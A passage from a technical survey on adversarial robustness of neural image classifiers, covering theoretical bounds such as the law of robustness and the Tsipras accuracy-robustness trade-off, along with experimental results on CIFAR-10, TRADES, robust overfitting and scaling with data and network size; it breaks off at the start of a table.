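This is weaker than the original law by a factor of about √d. Without isoperimetry, a smooth function need not be nearly constant. For instance, if the data lie along a line segment, the function can be high at one end and low at the other, no matter how many coordinates the inputs have.

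Wu and colleagues conclude that about n parameters may be enough for smooth fitting in general. This is only a possibility, because a weaker lower bound does not show that a smooth function of that size exists, and the stronger bound still holds on isoperimetric data. They also present their result as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights. But k in the conjecture is the number of hidden units, each with about d weights, so √(n/k) corresponds to √(nd/p), and their bound falls short of this by the same factor of √d. Husain and Balle (2021) had already obtained the conjectured rate for two-layer networks with bounded weights in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*.

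A further theorem by Wu and colleagues applies whatever the number of parameters or the size of the weights. It shows that any function that fits below the noise level has a K of at least order γ·n^(1/d). As more points fill a bounded region, neighbours get closer, and some of them have opposite labels by chance. For a million points, n^(1/d) is 1,000 in two dimensions but only 1.15 in 100 dimensions, so the effect matters only when the number of points is very large for the dimension.

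They infer that more data can make a model less robust, and suggest discarding some of the data or adding coordinates that spread the points out. Again, the difficulty comes from fitting the noise. A model that stops fitting at the noise level can use the extra data without becoming steeper. But Wu and colleagues also prove that, on some distributions, a smooth learner needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict well.

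### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The fixed-architecture theorem places no limit on the weights, whereas the law of robustness originally needed one. For networks with one hidden layer, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, removes this limit. The theorem, from a preprint dated July 2026, covers ReLU networks of the form

f(x) = Σ a_j·ρ(w_j·x + b_j) + v·x + c,

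with m hidden units and any real weights. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius 1 in at least three dimensions, or normally distributed with variance 1/d in each coordinate. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and have a noise level σ² > 0. If n is at least a constant times γ^(−2)·ln(8/δ) then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network that fits the data with an error of at most σ² − γ has

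K ≥ c_0·γ·√( n / ( (m + 1)·ln(C_0·(m + 1)·n·d/γ) ) ),

where c_0 and C_0 are fixed constants. Normally distributed inputs also require d ≥ 2·ln(8n/δ). Other activation functions made of finitely many straight pieces obey the same law. With q breakpoints, m + 1 becomes qm + 1.

Arbitrary weights are a problem for the grid argument because very large weights can cancel. For example, 1,000,000·ρ(x) − 999,999·ρ(x) equals ρ(x). Shmalo therefore counts the functions instead of the weights. Each hidden unit bends the function along a hyperplane, the set of inputs where w_j·x + b_j = 0. Units that share a hyperplane can be merged into one, as in the example. After merging, each hyperplane contains points where no other unit bends the function, so the slope changes there by exactly the size of that unit's coefficient. If the function has Lipschitz constant K, its slope in any direction lies between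 −K and K, so it can change by at most 2K.

A smooth network can therefore always be rewritten with moderate weights, so the grid argument applies again. On the sphere, the limit on a coefficient also depends on the position of its hyperplane. The argument fails in two dimensions, where the sphere is a circle, because a hyperplane meets the circle in at most two points and the bends of different units can cancel there.

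The result matches the conjecture except for the logarithm, and nobody knows whether the logarithm is necessary. For smooth activation functions, the conjecture remains open at most widths. Shmalo describes two layers as the critical depth because Bubeck and Sellke's three-layer network violates the law. But that network uses an artificial activation function, and Bubeck and Sellke left open whether deeper ReLU networks with unlimited weights can also violate it.

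Shmalo also builds a ReLU network with 2n hidden units that fits any labels with K below 5, provided the points are nearly at right angles to one another, as random points are in high dimensions. It is unknown whether any two-layer network of much smaller width can be as smooth as the law permits. In a small experiment with 192 randomly labelled points in 24 dimensions, Shmalo penalised steepness during training. Widening the network from 24 to 384 hidden units lowered the measured constant only from 5.5 to 4.8, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The law gives a necessary size, but ordinary training may not produce a network as smooth as that size permits.

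### Steep functions and unstable examples

The law of robustness limits how smooth a model can be, while the fixed-architecture theorem concerns wrong labels at or very near the data points. Neither result implies the other. The labels in the banded problem of Bastounis and colleagues contain no noise, so the law does not apply there. On noisy data, the law implies that a small model must be steep somewhere, but it does not identify any example that a small perturbation would push across the decision boundary.

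A stable classifier can have any Lipschitz constant above a certain minimum. Take a function f that labels its examples correctly and stably, with the threshold at 0. Multiply its output by 1,000 and cut off everything above 1 or below −1, which takes two more ReLU units:

g(x) = ρ(1000·f(x) + 1) − ρ(1000·f(x) − 1) − 1.

The functions f and g have the same decision boundary, so every example is as stable under g as under f, although g can be up to 1,000 times as steep. If f is at least 0.001 away from the threshold at every example, g also fits the labels −1 and 1 perfectly.

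Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even when its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the steep places may take up almost none of the space. The law limits the radius that one can prove from the Lipschitz constant. In the earlier example with 10,000 points and 10,000 parameters, that radius is at most about 0.1, but the true radius of stability could be anywhere up to about 0.7, the most that the distances between the points permit.

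Bubeck and Sellke credit Gao and colleagues with showing that if a family of functions can stably fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n points, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. This result supports the idea that stability itself takes extra capacity, but only for a family that has to handle all such data sets and labellings, and one particular data set may need much less.

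Depth also weakens the law much less than it weakens the fixed-architecture theorem. No data set could meet the theorem's sample condition for ten layers of 100 units, whereas the law weakens by only a factor of about √D for D layers, or almost not at all if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. With 784 inputs, the ten-layer network has about 170,000 parameters, so for 60,000 images with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, √(nd/p) is between 2.3 and 7.3. The formula therefore gives a meaningful figure at realistic sizes, with the same reservations about noise and constants as before.

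### Robust accuracy on new data

Fitting the training data smoothly is not the same as being accurate and stable on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for the squared error. Let e be a model's training error without perturbations and ε the perturbation radius. A perturbation changes the output by at most Kε, so the training error under the worst perturbations is at most (√e + Kε)². On new data the expected error is at least σ², with or without perturbations. The robust error on new data therefore exceeds the robust training error by at least

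σ² − (√e + Kε)².

If 10% of the labels are flipped, a perfect fit with K = 1 has a robust training error of at most 0.01 at radius 0.1, but an expected robust error of at least 0.36 on new data. Almost all of this gap comes from label noise, since it would be 0.36 even at radius zero.

More and colleagues derive lower bounds on K from the gap. For the whole class of smooth functions, they obtain the order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues did. For functions with a small robust error on new data, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius, and they conclude that its order changes at this local scale. However, the local bound is never of a higher order than n^(1/d), which already applies to every function that fits below the noise level, so it is no stricter. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters. The work links overfitting to a gap in robust error, but it does not show that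 a larger model would be more accurate or more stable on new data.

A network's size can matter even when there is no noise to fit. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies ReLU networks on two well-separated classes. A network with moderately more parameters than the data require can reach high robust accuracy on the training set. But on some tasks, robust accuracy on new data stays lower by a constant amount unless the network's size is exponential in the input dimension d.

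The earlier grid, with 16 positions along each coordinate, shows why these requirements can differ so much. A network has to give the right label around only n of the 16^d positions to be stable on its training set, but around nearly all of them to be stable on new data. Labeling nearly all of them correctly takes an enormous network if the labels follow no pattern.

These are worst-case tasks, and real images may have far more structure. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface within the input space, a network whose size is exponential in k is enough. If the constant in the exponent were 1, for example, the size would be about 10^340 for the 784 pixels of MNIST, but only about 22,000 for a ten-dimensional surface. For the 40 dimensions estimated for ImageNet, it would be about 2 × 10^17, which is far too large to build, although a particular task may need much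 less.

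## Data on which no classifier of any size has both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data for which no classifier is both accurate and stable, even with unlimited units, examples and computing time. A network can also be unstable because it is too small or because training missed better weights, but in those cases an accurate and stable classifier exists.

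### One strong coordinate and many faint ones

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 coordinates. The first coordinate, x_1, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. The coordinates are independent given the label. In this section, η is the size of this mean, not a perturbation. It is small, so each of these d coordinates is only weakly correlated with the label.

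When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single faint coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of 0.13%. The sign of the average is therefore 99.87% accurate, compared with 95% for the sign of x_1.

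Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 2η = 0.06. If the label is +1, subtracting 0.06 from a faint coordinate moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which is its mean when the label is −1. Each change is small next to the coordinate's standard deviation of 1, but all 10,000 changes shift the average in the same direction. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of x_1, which is always 1 or −1 before the attack.

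| Classifier: sign of | Accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 2η |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 95% | 95% |
| average of the faint coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| 2.94·x_1 + 0.06·(sum of the faint coordinates) | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The last row shows the most accurate classifier possible for this distribution. It weights each coordinate by the evidence it provides, and the faint coordinates together outweigh x_1.

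Random changes do almost no harm, as with the flat boundary described earlier. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the average is still about 99.9% accurate. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a weaker requirement of this kind, in which a label has to stay the same under most perturbations but not all. The highest score any classifier can reach under this requirement lies between the highest robust accuracy and the highest ordinary accuracy.

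### The limit on every classifier

Suppose that p is at least 1/2 and that the attacker can change each coordinate by at least 2η. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate. To prove the bound, let a be the classifier's error rate on examples where x_1 agrees with the label, and let b be its error rate where x_1 disagrees. Then pa + (1 − p)b ≤ δ.

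The attacker reverses the faint coordinates and leaves x_1 alone. An example with label +1 and x_1 = +1 then has the same distribution as an unperturbed example with label −1 and a misleading x_1. The classifier has no way to tell them apart, so each answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. On attacked examples where x_1 agrees with the label, the classifier is therefore right with probability b. By the same argument, it is right with probability a where x_1 disagrees. Its robust accuracy is at most

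pb + (1 − p)a ≤ [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − p)b + pa] ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

The first inequality holds because 1 − p is at most p.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The coordinate x_1 is misleading in 5% of examples, and a classifier that is 99% accurate must get at least four fifths of those right by relying on the faint coordinates over x_1. After the attack, relying on them gives the wrong answer in at least four fifths of the examples where x_1 is right. The classifier is therefore right in at most a fifth of those examples, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

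A classifier with an accuracy of 96% can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%. One with an accuracy of 95% can have a robust accuracy of at most 95%, which the sign of x_1 achieves. Classifiers can also come close to the bound at higher accuracies. For example, a classifier that uses the sign of x_1 on a random 18% of inputs and the average on the rest has an accuracy of 99% and a robust accuracy of 17%.

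Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, restates the example with the faint coordinates drawn from any two distributions that the perturbation exchanges, not only normal ones. If x_1 predicts the label correctly more than half of the time and the perturbation does not change it, any classifier more accurate than x_1 has a lower robust accuracy than x_1.

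### More units do not help, but adversarial training does

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it covers networks of every size and activation function. It also covers classifiers built with exact knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot help. In the banded problem of Bastounis and colleagues, the stable coordinate determines the label, but a network needs many units to compute the label from it. Here the single unit ρ(x_1) is enough, but the stable coordinate gives the correct label only 95% of the time.

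Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on these data but lowers ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with a standard loss, for η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives it an accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. With adversarial training, both are equal to p. A weight w on a faint coordinate adds ηw to the score of the right label on average, but an attacker with radius ε can subtract εw. When ε is at least 2η, the attacker can subtract at least twice what the coordinate adds on average, so adversarial training sets the coordinate's weight to zero.

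This example is constructed, and Tsipras and colleagues later softened their conclusion from it. They wrote in the abstract of the 2019 conference version that there "exists an inherent tension" between robustness and ordinary accuracy, but in the revised preprint they wrote that there may be one.

The conflict also depends on the radius and the norm. At a radius of 0.015, half of η, the average of the faint coordinates still has a robust accuracy of 93%. In the ℓ2 norm, reversing all 10,000 faint coordinates takes a perturbation of length 6. A perturbation of length 1 moves their average by only 0.01, or one standard deviation, which leaves the average with a robust accuracy of 97.7%. The sign of x_1 is right at most 95% of the time, so the average is both more accurate and more robust against this attacker.

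*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar effect for two normally distributed classes and an attacker who alters the whole data distribution. This trade-off disappears when perturbations are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

### Limits from high dimension

Other results cover whole classes of distributions and, like the law of robustness, rely on isoperimetry. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, 99.8% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. By the isoperimetric inequality, any region that covers half of the sphere has at least as much of the surface near it as a half sphere has. Almost every point therefore lies in or close to any such region, an effect called concentration.

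*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* applies this to classifiers. Choose a class c whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The inputs with other labels cover at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is close to one of them. For a random example of class c, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it or changes its answer within a distance ε is at least

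1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 ),

where n is the number of dimensions and V_c is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the sphere. If the class fills half of the sphere evenly, V_c is 2. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the probability is then at least 99%, whatever the classifier.

The theorem guarantees nothing when V_c is large enough. Suppose that one class lies where x_1 is above 0.5 and the other where x_1 is below −0.5. The sign of x_1 then labels every example correctly, and no perturbation of size up to 0.5 changes the label. This is consistent with the theorem because each class occupies less than one part in 10^60 of the sphere, which makes V_c that large. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises this objection to concentration arguments in general. The natural examples of a class may be a tiny fraction of the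 inputs that a network assigns to that class, and they may lie far from the boundary.

A similar theorem holds for images, treated as points in a unit cube with one coordinate per pixel value. If a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 is enough to get at least 99.9% of its examples misclassified, however many pixels there are. By comparison, the diagonal of a cube with 3,072 coordinates is about 55 long.

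The theorem has the same formula in the ℓ∞ norm but is much weaker, because a perturbation of size 1 can turn any image into any other. For example, if the data are uniformly distributed over the cube and the label depends on whether x_1 exceeds 1/2, a classifier that uses x_1 has robust accuracy of about 94% at the usual radius of 8/255.

How stable an accurate classifier can be depends on how widely each class spreads through the space, not on the number of pixels alone. For example, replacing each pixel of an image with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of coordinates by b², but it also multiplies every ℓ2 distance between images by b, so the smallest harmful perturbation keeps the same size relative to the image.

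Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the density condition. They assume that a generator, a function with Lipschitz constant L, turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image. Concentration applies to the d numbers, and the smoothness of the generator carries it over to the images. If no label covers more than half of the images, a perturbation of size t can change the label of at least a fraction

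1 − √(π/2) · exp( −t²/(2L²) )

of them. For t = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1 and a typical image has length √d, then 2L is 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

For a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculate that no classifier can withstand perturbations of 10% of an image's length on more than three quarters of the images. They also tested an adversarially trained network and found that perturbations of 0.2% were enough to change its labels for a quarter of the images. This is so far below the limit that the limit cannot explain the network's instability.

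### When the perturbation changes the true label

On a sphere with a different true label on each side of the equator, a classifier that always returns the true label is still unstable at nearly every point under the sphere theorem's definition, because a small step can cross the equator to the side where the other label is correct.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that many claims of a trade-off rest on counting perturbations that change the correct label against the classifier. They choose a reference classifier, such as human vision, and count a perturbation as harmful only if the reference label stays the same while the classifier goes from right to wrong. They prove that if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, minimising any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error gives a classifier with the highest possible accuracy,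 so there is no trade-off.

When every input has exactly one true label, the true labelling is itself a classifier that is accurate and stable against every perturbation that leaves the true label unchanged. So no theorem can rule out all classifiers under that condition. The fixed-architecture theorem assumes this condition and is still valid because it rules out only networks too small to represent the true labelling.

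The concentration theorems do not account for whether a perturbation changes the correct label. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* assumes that the original label stays correct after any perturbation, and Fawzi and colleagues count every change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is correct. They also point out that their bound applies to human vision, so if people can withstand all small perturbations, no smooth generator with very many random inputs can describe natural images.

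Concentration still limits classifiers that make some mistakes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, judged by the true label at each point. The isoperimetric inequality for small regions implies that at least 99% of all points lie within 0.15 of an input it mislabels. So on evenly spread data, a classifier must be almost perfectly accurate to keep its errors away from typical examples.

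In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, whether accuracy and stability conflict depends on the reference used to decide the correct label of a shifted example. If an attack shifts the faint coordinates of a typical example with label +1 and x_1 = +1 by 2η, someone who knows the distribution but is unaware of the attack would give odds of about 3.5 million to one that the label is −1. With the most accurate classifier as the reference, the shift has therefore changed the label, and the trade-off disappears.

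But suppose the reference is a person who sees only x_1. The shift then never changes the reference label, but it makes the classifier that averages the faint coordinates fail on about 95% of examples. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off can return when the reference is not the most accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may happen in practice, since networks surpass people on some benchmarks, possibly by using features that people ignore. If a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a faint change to its pixels, the person's answer is the better standard.

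Liu distinguishes perturbations that change the true class from those that do not, and claims a bound of the same form, δp/(1 − p), for some of the second kind. This bound cannot hold in general. If the classes are perfectly distinguishable, a classifier that returns the true class is 100% accurate before and after any such perturbation, but the bound would put its robust accuracy at zero.

### A radius that suits the data

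Another response is to require stability only to the extent that it is consistent with the labels. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) explains that a classifier can maximise ordinary accuracy by choosing the best label for each input separately. Stability requires neighbouring inputs to have the same label, and a larger radius extends this requirement to more inputs.

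Chowdhury and Urner (2021) show in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that if at most 1% of examples lie within r of the boundary of the most accurate classifier, that classifier's robust accuracy at radius r is within one percentage point of the best possible. Under the same condition, every classifier with the best robust accuracy has ordinary accuracy within one point of the best possible.

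A slightly larger radius can remove this guarantee. Suppose half of the data lie at 0 with label 0 and half at 0.2 with label 1. At a radius of 0.11, just over half the separation, the best robust accuracy is 50%. A classifier that always returns 0 achieves this but mislabels half of the data. A classifier with a threshold at 0.15 has the same robust accuracy and labels all of the data correctly, so robust accuracy alone can't be used to choose between them.

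Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose a separate radius for each input, equal to its distance from the boundary of the most accurate classifier. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines a classifier that is stable within regions of this kind and still has the highest possible accuracy.

In the example with 10,000 faint coordinates, the most accurate classifier's boundary is typically about 0.035 from an input in the ℓ∞ norm. Requiring stability up to that distance does not conflict with accuracy. But if an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.06, no classifier has a robust accuracy above the 95% that x_1 provides.

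## What trained image classifiers show

The photographs in CIFAR-10 belong to ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that labels 93.68% of the test images correctly. The network's accuracy falls to 73.71% under an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

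Each of the four causes from the first section could produce such a gap: too small an architecture, a training method that misses good weights, too little data, or data on which no classifier is both accurate and stable. For networks of the usual size, the experiments suggest that data and training are the main causes. A larger network also helps, but mostly when the amount of data also increases. More than a quarter of the errors that remain under attack involve altered images that people also struggle to recognise.

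### The distance between classes

Yang and colleagues checked whether different classes in four image collections lie at least twice the radius apart, as stability requires. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Collection | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smallest distance, in radii |
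|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The table leaves out a few images that appear twice with different labels, which no classifier can get right both times. One SVHN image is labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images are labelled both as a cat and as a dog.

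Every number in the last column is above 1. A classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is therefore accurate and stable on all the remaining training images. By the fixed-separation argument, some large enough ReLU network can match it.

These measurements prove little about unseen images. Suppose a new photograph of a cat lies 0.30 from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.25 from the nearest dog. Both distances are consistent with the table, but the nearest-class rule would misclassify the photograph as a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and stable on the whole distribution. Their conclusion that such a classifier exists depends on the assumption that the data they measured are representative of that distribution.

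The distances in the table rule out a conflict between accuracy and stability on the images measured, but not on new ones. The model of Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 faint coordinates, shows why. Yang and colleagues object that the model is unlike real images because its classes are not separated, but a finite sample from it would look well separated. Among 60,000 examples, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two with different labels would typically be about 4.4, more than 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. Some classifier is therefore accurate and stable on all 60,000, yet no classifier with 99% accuracy on new examples can have a robust accuracy above 19%.

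### Training on the test images

Yang and colleagues also trained networks that had access to the test images. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network with 40 layers and about 56 million weights. In this common type of image classifier, shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. The network labelled 100.00% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack at radius 0.031. Similar experiments on SVHN and MNIST gave robust accuracies of 99.90% and 99.98%.

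Training the same architecture with the same loss but without the test images gave a robust accuracy of 41.75% on CIFAR-10, 58 points lower than training with them. The two runs also used different optimisers, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.

The architecture is therefore large enough to label these 10,000 images accurately and stably, at least against the attack used, and adversarial training can find weights that do so. But the network may have memorised the images. Li and colleagues proved that, on some tasks, stability on new data requires a far larger network than stability on the training set, so the network's size could still limit its stability on new images.

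### Early experiments on size

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size directly. Their smallest MNIST network had a convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4, and then a layer of 64 units. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. They repeatedly doubled the numbers of filters and units, and four doublings gave their main network, with 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of weights, from about 13,000 in the smallest network to about 3.3 million in the main one.

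"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports training networks of different sizes on clean digits, on digits altered by a one-step attack, and on digits altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps. The attacks had a radius of 0.3. The smallest networks could learn to label clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Larger networks had lower loss on the altered digits. The main network correctly labeled 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of digits altered by the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

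On CIFAR-10, a residual network widened by a factor of ten had an accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

Training may have missed better weights for the smallest MNIST networks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes more generally that adversarial training needs a high-capacity model.

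*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that greater capacity brings real robustness. In its experiments, wider networks resisted attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, but not an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a different kind of optimisation. The paper attributes this to larger networks having smaller gradients, which mislead the first kind of attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network showed no large difference of this kind. Its accuracy was 45.8% against ordinary PGD and 46.8% against PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss, but they did not run Carlini and Wagner's full method in that test.

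Because results depend so much on the attack, researchers now usually compare networks on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD, and one needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, also invite results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, since a network may resist AutoAttack but fail against another attack.

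### Natural error and boundary error

An example can count against robust accuracy in two ways. The classifier may mislabel it even without a perturbation, or it may label it correctly but change its answer somewhere within the radius. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

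Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. For an example x with label y, it minimises

L( f(x), y ) + β · max L( f(x), f(x′) ),

where the maximum is over all x′ within the radius. The first term rewards the correct label. The second penalises any difference between the outputs at x and x′, whatever the label, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A larger β gives more weight to stability. The method won the final round of a 2018 competition on attacks and defences for image classifiers.

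Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the TRADES experiment and compared it with ordinary adversarial training, stopping each at its best point. The boundary error for their networks and for others on CIFAR-10 is the robust error minus the natural error.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
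| Ordinary (Yang and colleagues) | 6.2% | 93.8% | 100% | PGD, 10 steps |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 15.9% | 29.1% | 45.0% | PGD, 10 steps |
| Adversarial, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 13.9% | 29.3% | 43.2% | PGD, 10 steps |
| TRADES with synthetic data (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% | AutoAttack |

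With ordinary training, every correctly labelled test image is unstable. Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture adversarially and got a robust accuracy of 43.51%. Changing the loss was enough to remove much of the instability, so the training method is the main cause of the instability in the first row.

Boundary error is still the larger part of robust error after adversarial training. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has less natural error and less boundary error than the earlier networks, even though it was tested against a stronger attack.

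### Robust accuracy on training and test images

If an architecture is too small, its networks should perform poorly on the training images too. In the banded problem of Bastounis and colleagues, most or all of the guaranteed failures can be training examples. The next table shows robust accuracy on training and test images in Yang and colleagues' experiments, at the same radii as the earlier table.

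| Collection and training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network, TRADES with β = 6 | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| MNIST, larger network, TRADES with β = 6 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training | 90.5% | 82.3% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 6 | 91.2% | 48.6% |

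The smaller MNIST network's results are consistent with its size limiting its performance. It does about equally well on training and test images, and a larger network does better on both. Raising β from 1 to 6 made the smaller network less accurate and less stable, lowering its robust accuracy on test images from 96.6% to 93.7%. In the larger network, the same change raised robust accuracy from 98.1% to 98.7%.

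On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced weights that are stable on 93.5% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. The architecture can therefore be stable on many more images than the test result suggests. The 50-point gap means that much of the stability learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

Rice and colleagues showed that part of this gap develops late in training. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and reduced the step size of the weight updates after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images rose to 56.8% soon afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. Accuracy on clean test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

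The same decline occurred in all the datasets tested. Robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet at radius 4/255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same decline for a smaller residual network.

Stopping early prevents the decline, and 1,000 held-out images are enough to choose when to stop. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training did about as well as TRADES, so some of the progress credited to new losses came from stopping at a better time.

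Rice and colleagues also found that wider networks generally had higher robust accuracy on test images, both at their best point during training and at the end, though accuracy still fell between those points. A larger network can therefore do better on new images even when a smaller one is large enough to fit the training images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that the number of training examples affected the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks more than network size did.

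Several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the weights and training on blended images, did no better than stopping early. Adding data did better. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, the best robust accuracy of an 18-layer network rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

Yang and colleagues got a smaller gain without extra data by using dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.5% to 84.7% and robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 43 points to 26, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 91% to 79%.

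Theory supports the idea that too little data can limit stability even when classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that a linear classifier can separate stably. The number of examples needed for a stable classifier can grow with the number of coordinates, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on it. A linear classifier is large enough for these problems by assumption, so the need for more examples cannot be due to the classifier's size.

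Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can have almost no adversarial training error and still do well on new data, so a perfect fit to the training data is not in itself the problem. The proof requires conditions on data quality, class separation and perturbation size. The capacity needed depends on how smooth the target function is, and some gap between error on training data and error on new data is unavoidable. The results show only that such networks exist, so training may still find one that generalises badly.

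### More data and larger networks

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size and the amount of data together. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, made by generative models to resemble CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, the networks saw each image only once. The researchers trained them using TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step attack at radius 8/255.

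They measured the quality of the synthetic images by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. For data of a given quality, they fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and β is now an exponent. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

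The computation needed is about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

The fitted exponents imply that the best N grows as the 0.48 power of the computation, and the best D as the 0.52 power. At this optimum, 48% of the loss that further growth could remove comes from the size term and 52% from the data term, so neither size nor data alone is the limit. The size term describes the networks that training found, so it does not show whether better weights exist in the smaller ones.

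Earlier record-setting networks did not divide their computation well. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the RobustBench table, which gives the clean accuracies for the two 2023 networks below. The parameter count for the last network can be calculated from its layer sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
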